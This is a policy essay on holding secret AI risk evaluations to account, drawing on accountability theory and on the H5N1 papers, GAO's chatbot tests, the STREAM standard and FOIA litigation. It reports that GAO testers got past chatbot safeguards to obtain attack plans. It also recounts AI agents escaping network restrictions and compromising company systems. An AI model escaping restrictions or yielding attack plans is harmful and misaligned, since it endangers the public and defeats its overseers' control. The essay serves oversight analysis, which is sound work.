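# Holding AI risk experts answerable when security limits what the public can see

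## What answerability requires, and what secrecy, expertise and haste take away

Before an AI company releases a frontier model (a model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far), it usually runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Some test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Company staff, government testing institutes and ministers use the results to decide whether the model may be released, to whom, and with what restrictions. Often they cannot publish all of the evidence, because a full set of tasks and answers could help people trying to cause such harm. Few outsiders could judge the evidence even if they had it, and the decision may have to be made within days or hours.

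The experts who decide can still be wrong, and some have a stake in the outcome, so other people have reason to ask how they reached a decision and to try to get a bad one reversed. Political theorists studied this problem in central banks, security services and courts long before AI, and have developed fairly precise terms for it.

### Who decides, and who may object

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies build the models and make the decisions, independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only inside their own borders. This is slightly oversimplified, since a minister with legal power to block a release also makes decisions, and a testing institute's advice may in practice determine the decision if nobody else has seen the evidence.

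Those likely to object are the developer, experts elsewhere who read the same kind of evidence differently, users, and the public that bears the risk. They are not equally equipped to do so. A developer facing a delay has lawyers, technical staff and its own copy of the model. Someone who would be harmed by a wrongly released model has none of these and may never learn that a decision was made. Excessive caution will therefore probably be challenged more often than excessive haste, whichever mistake is more common.

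An invented case illustrates the difficulties. A government institute tests a new model on 40 private tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability. The institute's published rule sets a risk threshold, a level fixed in advance at which a stated action is due. If the model solves at least 24 of the tasks (60%), the government delays its release. The model solves 26, and the minister has 48 hours to order the delay or allow the release.

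The margin is thin enough that if the institute wrongly credited the model with three solutions, the correct score is 23 and the rule would not justify a delay. The score might also be too low, because the testers may have given the model poor tools when it could have solved 32 tasks with better ones. Or the count may be right, but the tasks may have little to do with real danger. These are ordinary objections, and each needs different evidence.

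### Answerability

In *¿Qué es la rendición de cuentas?* ("What is accountability?"), a Spanish reworking of his 1999 chapter, the political scientist Andreas Schedler divides accountability into two parts. Answerability is officials' obligation to report their decisions and to justify them in public. Enforcement is the capacity to punish officials who violate their duties.

Answerability is a decision-maker's duty to inform others of a decision, justify it and face their questions. It covers both facts and reasons. An institute could scrupulously report that the model solved 26 tasks but never explain why the line is at 24 and not 30. Schedler also insists that giving an account is a dialogue. Even a full press release doesn't meet that standard, because whoever demands the account must be able to ask uncomfortable questions, and to ask again if the answer is poor.

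Schedler's example of accountability without enforcement is Nigeria's Second Republic (1979–1983), where a code of conduct required officials to declare their assets. The bureau in charge of checking the declarations never had the staff or money to investigate properly, and the legislature never passed the law needed to set up a tribunal to punish offenders. Officials had nothing to fear, and corruption got out of control.

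Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must answer. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. The same person can be a forum in one relationship and an actor in another. In the 40-task case, the minister is a forum for the institute, which reports its score to her, and an actor before parliament, which can ask why she acted on that score.

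Bovens deliberately chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions". Bad publicity can count as a consequence, and so can a veto over the decision. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, often has no power of enforcement but can expose a failing to parliament, which then presses the minister, who presses the agency.

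For Bovens, an exchange with no possible consequence is not accountability. Schedler argues that practices can lack information, justification or punishment and still count as accountability. One of his examples is a central bank whose governors decide in secret, away from political pressure, and explain themselves publicly afterwards. Outsiders can follow the effects of central bankers' decisions in prices and interest rates, but they have much less to check when an AI testing institute delays a model because of what it might have done. An explanation with no possible consequence behind it therefore deserves less credit when it comes from such an institute. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the stricter view for AI. They argue that a written record of a decision provides only answerability, and that the responsible person's name on it is "decoration" if the record can change nothing.

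### Contestability

A minister can therefore answer every question put to her and still leave a mistaken decision unchanged. A challenger also wants contestability, which is a practical opportunity to challenge a decision in front of someone who can change it.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit set out what someone needs to challenge a decision. The challenger needs reasons and evidence for disputing it, a channel for bringing the challenge, and a forum that will hear the challenge and can respond. Pettit's requirement for a forum is narrower than Bovens's use of the word, which includes a journalist who can hear an account but cannot lift a delay.

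Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, compares citizens with newspaper editors. The people act collectively as the author of policy through elections, and separately as its editors through courts, appeals and opposition, striking out what does not serve the common interest. One danger he has in mind is that insiders secretly work their own interests into policy, which elections alone are bad at catching. For the editing to work, a challenger must be able to argue "with some prospect of success" and to trigger an impartial adjudication. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014) puts the requirement more loosely, as access to points in the political system where citizens can press policymakers to reconsider. Such pressure is useful, but it does not give a developer an impartial judge if they can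 only lobby the minister who made the decision.

In Pettit's comparison, editors also control a newspaper when they change nothing, because writers anticipate their objections and censor themselves, and an article that the editors could have stopped but didn't becomes partly theirs. Citizens with a working right of challenge influence officials in the same way. This reasoning holds only if the citizens could have objected. If nobody outside the institute knew that it had tested a model, the lack of complaints about the test doesn't show whether people accept it.

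### Why transparency is only a means

Bovens avoids calling all of this transparency, because information can be open to everyone without any particular forum scrutinising it. Suppose the institute put all 40 tasks and the model's answers on its website an hour after the minister's decision. That would be very transparent, but it would give the developer no hearing and oblige nobody to reply to an expert who found three scoring errors.

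Officials can also be held answerable without publicity, at least in principle. A judge who reads the tasks in private can question the institute and overturn the minister's order even if the public never sees them. Schedler goes further and treats opacity as the reason accountability exists. If outsiders could observe everything that officials do and think, they would not need to ask. On his account, demanding explanations is a way to cope with ignorance that nobody can fully remove.

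He is nonetheless wary of confidential accountability, which he argues generally lacks credibility. He cites Mexico's rule that officials must declare their assets but need not make the declarations public. This is a serious problem for any scheme that lets a trusted few see the evidence on everyone else's behalf, because even if they do the job well, the public has only their word for it.

### What each obstacle removes

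By removing evidence, secrecy takes away much of the basis for a challenge. If the developer is told only "26 out of 40", it cannot point to the three solutions that should not have counted. It can still say that tests of this type are often unreliable, or that 60% is an odd threshold, but the minister can dismiss such general complaints with a general reply.

A judge who is given every task, every answer and the scoring notes may still have no idea whether a half-finished attack on a practice network counts as a solution. Specialist content leaves both the forum and the challenger unable to judge the evidence. The judge will probably defer to the institute, asking only whether it followed its procedure, which she can assess, and not whether it was right.

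Specialists can also fail to understand the evidence they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Putting experts on the forum therefore reduces this obstacle but does not remove it.

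Haste takes away the chance to object. How much that matters depends partly on when accountability should happen. Bovens treats it as retrospective, with actors answering to a forum after they have acted. Ackerman (2004), in *Accountability & Society*, a concept paper for a World Bank workshop, disagrees and points to American administrative law. Before an agency can put a new regulation into effect, it must disclose the content, justify it, and defend it in court if civil society groups challenge it. Critics complain that this slows government down. Ackerman concedes that agencies spend significant time on these steps, but denies that this makes them any less a form of accountability.

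Whether an AI decision is reviewed before or after it takes effect should depend on whether it can be undone. A developer that wins its case three weeks late has lost three weeks, which may be expensive, but a model whose files anyone could download for three weeks cannot be recalled. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if someone can intervene before the consequences set in. They also warn of a sham version, in which officials log an objection after the decision, leaving a record that someone heard the dissent, though too late for it to change anything.

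### Why they are worse together

Each obstacle has a familiar remedy, and the remedy for one tends to rely on the absence of the others.

The usual answer to secrecy is to let a few trustworthy outsiders see the evidence. If the evidence is highly technical, they must be specialists, and in a young field many of the specialists have worked for the companies or institutes they would be checking. Vetting them may well take more than 48 hours.

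When technical content is hard for laypeople to judge, the usual remedy is open disagreement among experts. Experts publish, repeat each other's tests and find each other's mistakes, and a layperson can learn a lot from seeing who has to back down. Secrecy prevents experts from sharing the material freely, and a short deadline leaves no time to repeat the tests.

Haste has the most attractive remedy, which is to act now and review later. But the review is only as good as the evidence available to the reviewers and their competence to assess it. If the tasks remain secret and the reviewers cannot follow them, the review will repeat the first decision, and the minister's temporary delay will become permanent without anybody having tested the grounds for it.

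Some of the argument can happen before a model is tested. Pettit notes that editors save themselves trouble by issuing guidelines before anyone submits an article, and he sees room for the same kind of "proactive" contestation in politics. Outsiders could dispute the 24-task threshold, the scoring method and the minister's powers months ahead, in public and without a deadline. But they cannot settle in advance whether this model really solved those 26 tasks.

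### Justifying the secret itself

These problems matter mainly because secrecy can be legitimate, as most people accept. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that democracy requires publicity, yet some policies that citizens would endorse cannot work if officials disclose them. He concludes that officials may keep something secret only if they justify that decision in a process that is not secret. The institute may therefore withhold the 40 tasks, provided that it argues openly for withholding them and lets others argue back.

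Schedler takes a similar position. He accepts that central bank governors and juries may deliberate in private, but asks that officials at least explain their decisions later and defend their reasons in public. This lets people condemn a bad secret after the event, whereas Thompson's condition lets them dispute the secrecy while it is still in force.

Thompson's condition presupposes that people know there is a secret to argue about. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen calls a secret deep if a small group of similarly placed officials conceals its existence, so that outsiders cannot learn about it, check it or influence how the group uses it. He calls it shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding information and can form some idea of what it contains. Most secrets lie between the two, and their depth depends on how many people know, what kinds of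 people they are, how much they know and when they find out. A secret shared by ten officials in one office is deeper than one shared by ten people across a ministry, a court and an opposition party.

The 40 tasks are a shallow secret, because the developer and the public know that the tasks exist, how many there are, what score triggers a delay and who applies the rule. Secrecy about the rules means withholding the criteria, the authority or the existence of a decision process, as distinct from the details of a case. The institute would be practising it if it had never announced the threshold, or the fact that it tests models at all. This kind of secrecy makes decisions far harder to contest, and it is harder to excuse, since an attacker learns next to nothing from a threshold of 24 out of 40. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same distinction in their proposed records of AI decisions.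 Under their proposal, classification may cover the content of a record but never its existence, and whoever withholds something must say why and for how long.

Officials could technically comply with such a rule by using a stock phrase about national security. Schedler admits that the border between legitimate and illegitimate secrets is often blurred, and he describes much of the struggle for accountability as a struggle to redraw it. A specific reason gives outsiders something to dispute. If the institute says that it withholds all 40 tasks because each describes a working method of attack, a security researcher who has seen none of them can reply that the model's score on a task is different from a description of the method, and ask why the institute must hide both.

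## Which details of an AI risk evaluation need to be withheld

The institute's file on the 40-task case contains a threshold that is safe to publish and working attack methods that are not. If officials classify the whole file, they protect the methods but also stop outsiders from arguing about the threshold.

The details of an AI risk evaluation range roughly from harmless to dangerous. The least sensitive are the legal authority for the decision and the rule that the minister applied, followed by the risk threshold, the identity of the evaluators and the overall result. The test tasks are more sensitive, as are the methods that testers used to get past the model's safeguards (the refusals, filters and account checks that a developer puts between a user and a dangerous answer). Hazardous technical content, such as a weapon design, is the most dangerous, and may appear in a task, in the marking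 notes or in the model's reply.

### Three reasons for withholding

Officials and companies may withhold a detail because publishing it would endanger the public, spoil the test, or reveal confidential commercial information. People often call all three reasons "security", but they justify hiding different things from different people.

Danger to the public is the strongest reason to withhold details, but it applies to the fewest of them. Its strength depends on what a passage would let readers do that they could not do already. The reason is weaker if a textbook describes the same method or the developer has since fixed the flaw, though it may still apply.

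Disclosing a test's tasks can make its results unreliable even if the disclosure endangers no one. A developer that obtains the 40 tasks could train its next model to fail them while leaving the underlying ability intact, since developers normally want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Published tasks can also distort the score by accident, because developers train models on web text, and a model may then solve a task from memory.

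The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), argues that disclosure lets people game a system only if they can change whatever the criterion measures, the change takes little effort or money, and it is not a genuine improvement. He finds that these conditions rarely hold together in the systems he writes about, which make decisions about people in areas such as credit and health insurance.

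Institutes have good reason to keep live test tasks private, but less reason to hide the threshold. A developer that knows the threshold is 24 might aim for 23. If it does so by making the model less able to cause harm, the rule has worked. The developer might instead submit a deliberately weakened version of the model, but that is a testing problem that hiding the threshold would do little to solve.

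Commercial confidentiality can also be a fair reason to withhold details, such as when an evaluation file describes how a developer built an unreleased model. Cofone accepts trade secrecy in competitive consumer markets, but objects when companies use it to hide how they validated a system or how its errors are distributed. His example is nH Predict, an AI tool that the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care. According to a lawsuit, patients won roughly nine in ten of their appeals against the insurer's denials, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. The company could have published both figures without revealing any code. A testing institute could similarly publish how often a second marker changes a score, which matters a great deal when a model is only two solutions above the threshold.

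The reasons also differ in how long they last and whom they justify keeping details from. The risk of spoiling a test justifies keeping the tasks from developers, but not from a judge. That risk ends when the institute retires the tasks. Commercial confidentiality protects a developer from its rivals, but gives it no reason to withhold details from a regulator. Danger to the public can last for decades, but it is a poor reason to hide a model's answers from the company that already has the model.

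### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced the terms usually used to argue that information is too dangerous to release. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm directly or enables someone to cause harm. The paper catalogues such harms without trying to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so showing that a detail fits one of its categories does not settle whether to withhold it.

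Three of his categories matter most here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information already available, because this shows an attacker with thousands of possible plans which ones the experts fear.

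The bottom layers of an evaluation file mostly contain data hazards. The other two categories can appear in much higher layers. An attacker who reads an announcement that a model solved 26 of 40 tasks learns that the model might be worth trying. But the attacker cannot get the model if the minister has delayed it, and can find out for themselves if she has released it. Knowing the score probably helps the attacker only a little, and it would have to help a lot to justify hiding the fact that the whole decision is based on.

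Pieces of information that are harmless separately may also be harmful together. Suppose one institute lists the stages of an attack without details. A second publishes every model's score on each stage, and a third lists the models that anyone can download and run without safeguards. Each publication is defensible, but a reader with all three can tell which of those models to use for each stage of the attack.

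American government lawyers call this the mosaic theory. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), David Pozen argues that courts have accepted it too readily. Nearly any fact might be the missing piece of some mosaic, so claims based on the theory are very hard to disprove. But the danger is sometimes real. It is reasonable to ask anyone who relies on the theory to identify the other pieces, at least to someone entitled to see them. An official who can't do this has given no more reason to hide one detail than any other.

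### What each layer is worth

The table compares what an attacker gains from each layer with what a challenger loses if that layer is withheld. It also covers developers that would use the information to game a test.

| Layer | What an attacker gains from it | What a challenger loses without it | Would a summary serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority and decision rule | Almost nothing | Any way to argue that the minister exceeded her powers or ignored her own rule | No. The exact wording matters and is safe to publish |
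| Risk threshold | Very little, though a developer might aim just below it | The chance to argue that the line is in the wrong place or that the model did not reach it | No. The number is already short |
| Identity of the evaluators | People to threaten, bribe or hack | The chance to spot conflicts of interest or missing expertise | Usually. Employers, qualifications and financial ties matter more than names |
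| Overall result | A hint about which model to try | Any way to compare the score with the rule | Yes, if it includes the number of tasks, the margin of error and the test conditions |
| Test tasks | Sometimes a method of attack; for a developer, material to train on | The chance to find wrongly marked tasks, or tasks that have little to do with real danger | Partly. Topics, marking rules and safe examples help, but do not expose individual errors |
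| Methods of getting past safeguards | A way to repeat the misuse until the developer fixes the weakness | For the developer, the means to reproduce the result; for others, a sense of how hard the testers tried | For the public, mostly: time spent, testers' skill and success rate. For the developer, no |
| Hazardous technical content | Possibly a missing step towards mass harm | The chance to check whether the model's answer would work | Only for general criticism. Someone qualified has to read the content itself |

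There is almost no case for secrecy in the first two rows. In the third, an institute may have good reason to protect its staff by withholding their names. A challenger doesn't need the names if they know, for example, that half of the team used to work for the developer's main competitor.

Summaries can help critics examine some doubts about the 40-task case but not others. A critic who suspects the testers gave the model poor tools can learn a lot from a description of the tools, the time allowed and the number of attempts. One who thinks the tasks have little to do with real danger can argue from a list of topics and a few examples. But if the institute wrongly credited the model with three solutions, a summary is unlikely to reveal the error, because its writer probably believed the solutions were correct.

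### The H5N1 papers

The best-known dispute over the bottom layers comes from biology. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

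The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but redact the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

This advice was not binding. The journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, for example to check whether viruses in poultry had acquired the same mutations. Redaction could limit only the data hazard, because the idea was already public. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta that September.

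In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. In February the World Health Organization brought 22 people together in Geneva, many of them flu specialists. They favoured full publication after a delay, partly because nobody could quickly set up a system for deciding who should receive the hidden details and on what conditions.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. The authors had clarified several points, including that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Members also heard new evidence about risks and benefits, some of it in a classified briefing. They now unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's, subject to some further clarification.

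Michael Osterholm, an infectious-disease specialist on the board, wrote to the National Institutes of Health, which administered the board and had also funded the research. He complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the outcome they got, and that members had heard a one-sided account of the risks and benefits. The US government still accepted the new advice. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

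The reversal does not prove that the December advice was wrong. It was reasonable to be cautious while the manuscripts were unclear, because a journal can publish a withheld passage later but cannot take back a published one. But this argument supports withholding in every case, and it does not account for the harm to people who need the information in the meantime. The board's first plan depended on a channel for reaching those people, which nobody had built.

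Osterholm's complaint is hard to judge from outside because part of the meeting was closed. But the public knew that the board had changed its mind and that a third of the voting members had dissented over one paper. Critics could press officials on these facts, which gave no help to anyone trying to make a virus. An AI testing institute could just as safely disclose a split among its experts.

### The GAO tests of 2026

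The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, faced similar choices about what to print in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its report on tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators chose these platforms using survey and web-traffic data, according to MeriTalk (2026), and randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to an electrical grid attack scenario. They ran the tests in spring 2026 without telling the developers, FedScoop reported in *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

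The tests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but GAO says its investigators got past them with common techniques. Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce information for an attack. GAO checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable. The plans contained mistakes, including misplaced roads in one case and high walls that would have hidden the targets in another, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that investigators also changed some checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction.

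GAO published the scenarios, the time taken, the companies' replies and a table of results, with the platforms identified only as A to D. The table shows, for example, whether each platform suggested a method and a location. FedScoop reports that GAO withheld its prompts, the specific "recipes" for the attacks and the name of the platform that produced each result. According to IBTimes UK, the stated reason was that disclosure could help others reproduce the experiments.

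That is a good reason for withholding prompts and recipes, which belong to the bottom layers of the table. It is a weaker reason for hiding which platform did what. Knowing this might save an attacker some time, but GAO had already announced that all four platforms produced usable information. Naming the platforms might also have encouraged readers to rank the companies on tests that did not support a ranking, but that isn't a security reason, and GAO could have dealt with it by printing a warning. Without the names, a senator cannot use the public report to ask a particular company about its own result.

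WFTV reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system but said it could not verify GAO's findings. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. Even a careful public summary does not provide that detail.

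Anthropic's other objections did not depend on secret material. It pointed out that GAO had given the platforms different scenarios and had no comparison group working without AI, so the tests could not measure "uplift", the help a user gets beyond what they could do without AI. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed that the tests captured one moment, included too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons among platforms. IBTimes UK says that GAO thought a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

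Yet in its own summary, GAO credits the platforms with turning existing information into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". GAO had not measured speed, and anyone can make this criticism without seeing the prompts. If the claim is right, the mosaic problem is also worse, because the platforms' contribution was to combine information that already existed.

OpenAI could be more specific because it evidently had the requests made to ChatGPT and could argue about individual answers. It complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and outside sources. It also reviewed 325 responses and reran the requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally produced more refusals and safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK. FedScoop adds that OpenAI found that three of the original responses fell short of its policies,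 and said the newer model refused the prompts behind them. Nobody outside the company verified these results in the report.

GAO's Kevin Walsh described discussing more than 300 prompts with a company he did not name. Its representatives said that a third of the prompts had led to harmless answers, another third to refusals and the rest to something less harmful. Walsh replied that investigators still got what they were after. A low average rate of harmful answers is reassuring about ordinary users, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only a few successes. For each platform, GAO could publish the rate of harmful answers and whether investigators eventually got what they were after, without printing any prompt.

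Google, which develops Gemini, replied that GAO had tested earlier models and that it continues to improve its models. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, also said it had made improvements. According to FedScoop, it argued that GAO's paid American accounts had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. If the companies have fixed the weaknesses, there is less reason to keep withholding the old prompts. Before publishing the prompts, GAO would still need to check that the same techniques don't work on other models.

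### The STREAM reporting standard

Some of these disputes arise because nobody agreed beforehand on what a report should contain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues proposed a standard for what model reports, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results, should say about chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and included a three-page template.

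A developer that follows STREAM explains which threat a test is meant to detect and what score would be worrying, and gives an example question. It reports the number of questions, how answers were marked and how the answer key was checked. It also describes which version of the model it tested, whether safeguards were active and how testers tried to bring out the model's full ability. It reports the results with a measure of uncertainty and either a human baseline or an explanation of why there is none. Anthropic's complaint about the missing comparison group is similar to the point about a human baseline, although GAO was not running a chemical or biological benchmark.

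The developer then has to explain how it got from the score to its conclusion, including what results would have changed its mind, how long staff had to interpret the evidence and whether they disagreed. These facts would help someone challenge the conclusion, and it is difficult to see how a weapon-maker could use any of them.

STREAM lets a developer leave details out of the public report if they are too sensitive to print. The developer should say that it has done so and explain why, and it can show the full version to a trusted outside body such as a government institute. Because readers know that something has been withheld, the secret is what Pozen calls shallow. If the report includes an example question, it can often be a harmless one.

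The standard governs what developers report, so it cannot ensure that their tests were good. A developer could fully complete the template and still have wrongly credited a solution. Finding that error would take an outside evaluator with access to the unredacted answers.

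## Making officials and companies give reasons for withholding

A developer that follows STREAM has to explain why it left a detail out of its report, but nobody has to check the explanation. For half a century, American judges have checked government agencies' reasons for withholding records. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If it refuses, the requester can sue.

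### The Vaughn index

Such a suit is hard to argue because only one side has read the documents. In the early 1970s the law professor Robert Vaughn asked for the Civil Service Commission's evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The commission refused, and defended its refusal with little more than a sworn statement that exemptions applied. Vaughn could not dispute anything so vague, and the trial judge would have had to read every page to check it. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. told the government to itemise what it was withholding and to tie each justification to particular passages. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index.

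An entry usually gives a document's date, type, length, author and recipients. It names the exemption claimed for each withheld part and explains why the exemption fits. Since 2016, unless another law forbids disclosure, agencies have also had to show that they can foresee harm from it. The entry must not reveal the withheld information, so it describes what kind of information a passage contains.

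Suppose the institute in the 40-task case were a US agency. In its entry for the marking notes, it might state that they are 18 pages long and that pages 4 to 18 describe working attacks. The developer would then know that the first three pages cover something else and could ask for them. Those pages may well contain the rule for crediting half-finished attacks.

Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so one dangerous paragraph does not by itself justify withholding a whole file. If an agency says it cannot separate them, a 1977 ruling, *Mead Data Central v. Air Force*, requires it to describe what proportion of the document is exempt and how the exempt material is spread through it.

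The judge is supposed to decide afresh whether an exemption applies. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in a suit filed in 2022 that judges read the exemptions narrowly and that the agency must justify what it withholds. An agency that explains its withholding poorly can therefore be made to release the information. In a suit filed in 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the CIA either to redo its index entries for 15 documents or to release those documents in full. It also demanded better reasons for the redactions in two others. About two months later, the CIA had reprocessed all 36 documents in dispute and released eight of them without redactions.

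A judge who doubts an index can read the documents in private, but does not have to, and may not see everything. In *Council on American-Islamic Relations – Connecticut v. US Citizenship and Immigration Services*, the plaintiffs challenged the withholding of four documents. The government gave the judge a redacted copy of only one.

Inspecting records in private also does little to make a judge an expert, which is one reason judges tend to defer to agencies on national security. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not review whether records were properly classified. Congress overrode a presidential veto the next year to allow that review, but courts still give substantial weight to an official's sworn account of the danger. In practice a judge mostly asks whether the account is specific, logical, plausible and uncontradicted by the evidence. An agency may sometimes refuse to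 confirm or deny that it has any records, which leaves nothing to index.

### The framework for testing frontier models

The Trump administration's rules for reviewing frontier models have become a test of this procedure. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified process and a voluntary framework. Officials would use the classified process to measure models' cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers would give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom developers and officials would choose together. The order does not describe the framework as classified, and it states that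 the section containing these plans does not authorise mandatory licensing.

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official said the government will not necessarily "broadcast" material to everyone, even if it is unclassified. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Even they may not have a copy to consult, since in September Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) described companies as essentially relying on memory.

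Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose files anyone can download. During the government's review, developers would have to store a model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the company has to publish a review's results or disclose that the company took part.

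This is largely secrecy about the rules. The public knows that a framework exists, but if officials delay a model, nobody outside the process can tell whether they followed the framework. The developer knows somewhat more, but it has to rely on its staff's memory of the meeting.

### The argument over publishing it

Officials have given few reasons for keeping the framework private. Semafor asked the White House for its reasons in August and got no reply. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports the White House's argument that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information.

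The journalist Reed Albergotti made a fuller case for secrecy in Semafor. He thinks the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on what is coming. That could be valuable for cyber attack and defence, and a government would want to keep it private anyway. He also suspects the process is too immature for there to be much to hide: "there isn't a ball to hide yet". But he grants that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret, and that secret reviews do not inspire confidence.

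His point about strategic value is a good reason to hide what officials learn during the 30 days, such as a model's ability to break into a particular kind of system, but it doesn't seem to apply to the definition of a covered model. The process is immature, which may explain why the framework is thin but doesn't justify hiding it. If officials have not yet decided what "state of the art" means, outsiders could usefully point that out before a company's release date depends on the definition.

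The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that officials should withhold whatever could help someone mount a cyberattack, but argues that targeted restrictions would be enough. It sees no justification for hiding the evaluation criteria or the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art". It also warns that secrecy invites suspicion whatever officials decide, because people may attribute an approval to cronyism and question the motives behind a refusal.

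Others object on more practical grounds. Firms that were not briefed may stay out because they know too little about what they would be joining, according to Semafor. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration seemed destined to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had. Fortune (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 9 September a coalition wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy nonprofit, released the letter, and Semafor counted more than two dozen signatories from the left and the right. Some of these critics want stricter rules for AI and others want fewer, so their agreement about publication is unlikely to come from a shared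 view of how strict the rules should be.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two of its models. This weakens any argument officials might make that the arrangement need not be published because companies are free to decline it.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, the legal authority for it, the names of the participants, and information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. Protect Democracy (2026) also asked in advance for a Vaughn index and for the explanation *Mead Data* requires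 when releasable material can't be separated from exempt material.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the procedure and the contractual terms. It does not ask for the benchmarks or thresholds, and it states that the group does not want classified information. It argues that hidden rules prevent oversight, because Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, courts cannot review an action they cannot identify, and a company that officials leave out cannot find out why.

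The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The reply came on 17 August and Protect Democracy appealed the next day, according to the *Declaration* of Deana El-Mallawany (2026), one of the group's lawyers. When the group sued on 1 September, no agency had produced any records, according to its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Protect Democracy, 2026). The group argued that waiting would make the records useless. New models were already going through the review, and the legal protections for companies that share information with GOLD EAGLE would expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them. The group's draft order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to hand over the records, with a Vaughn index, by the end of the month.

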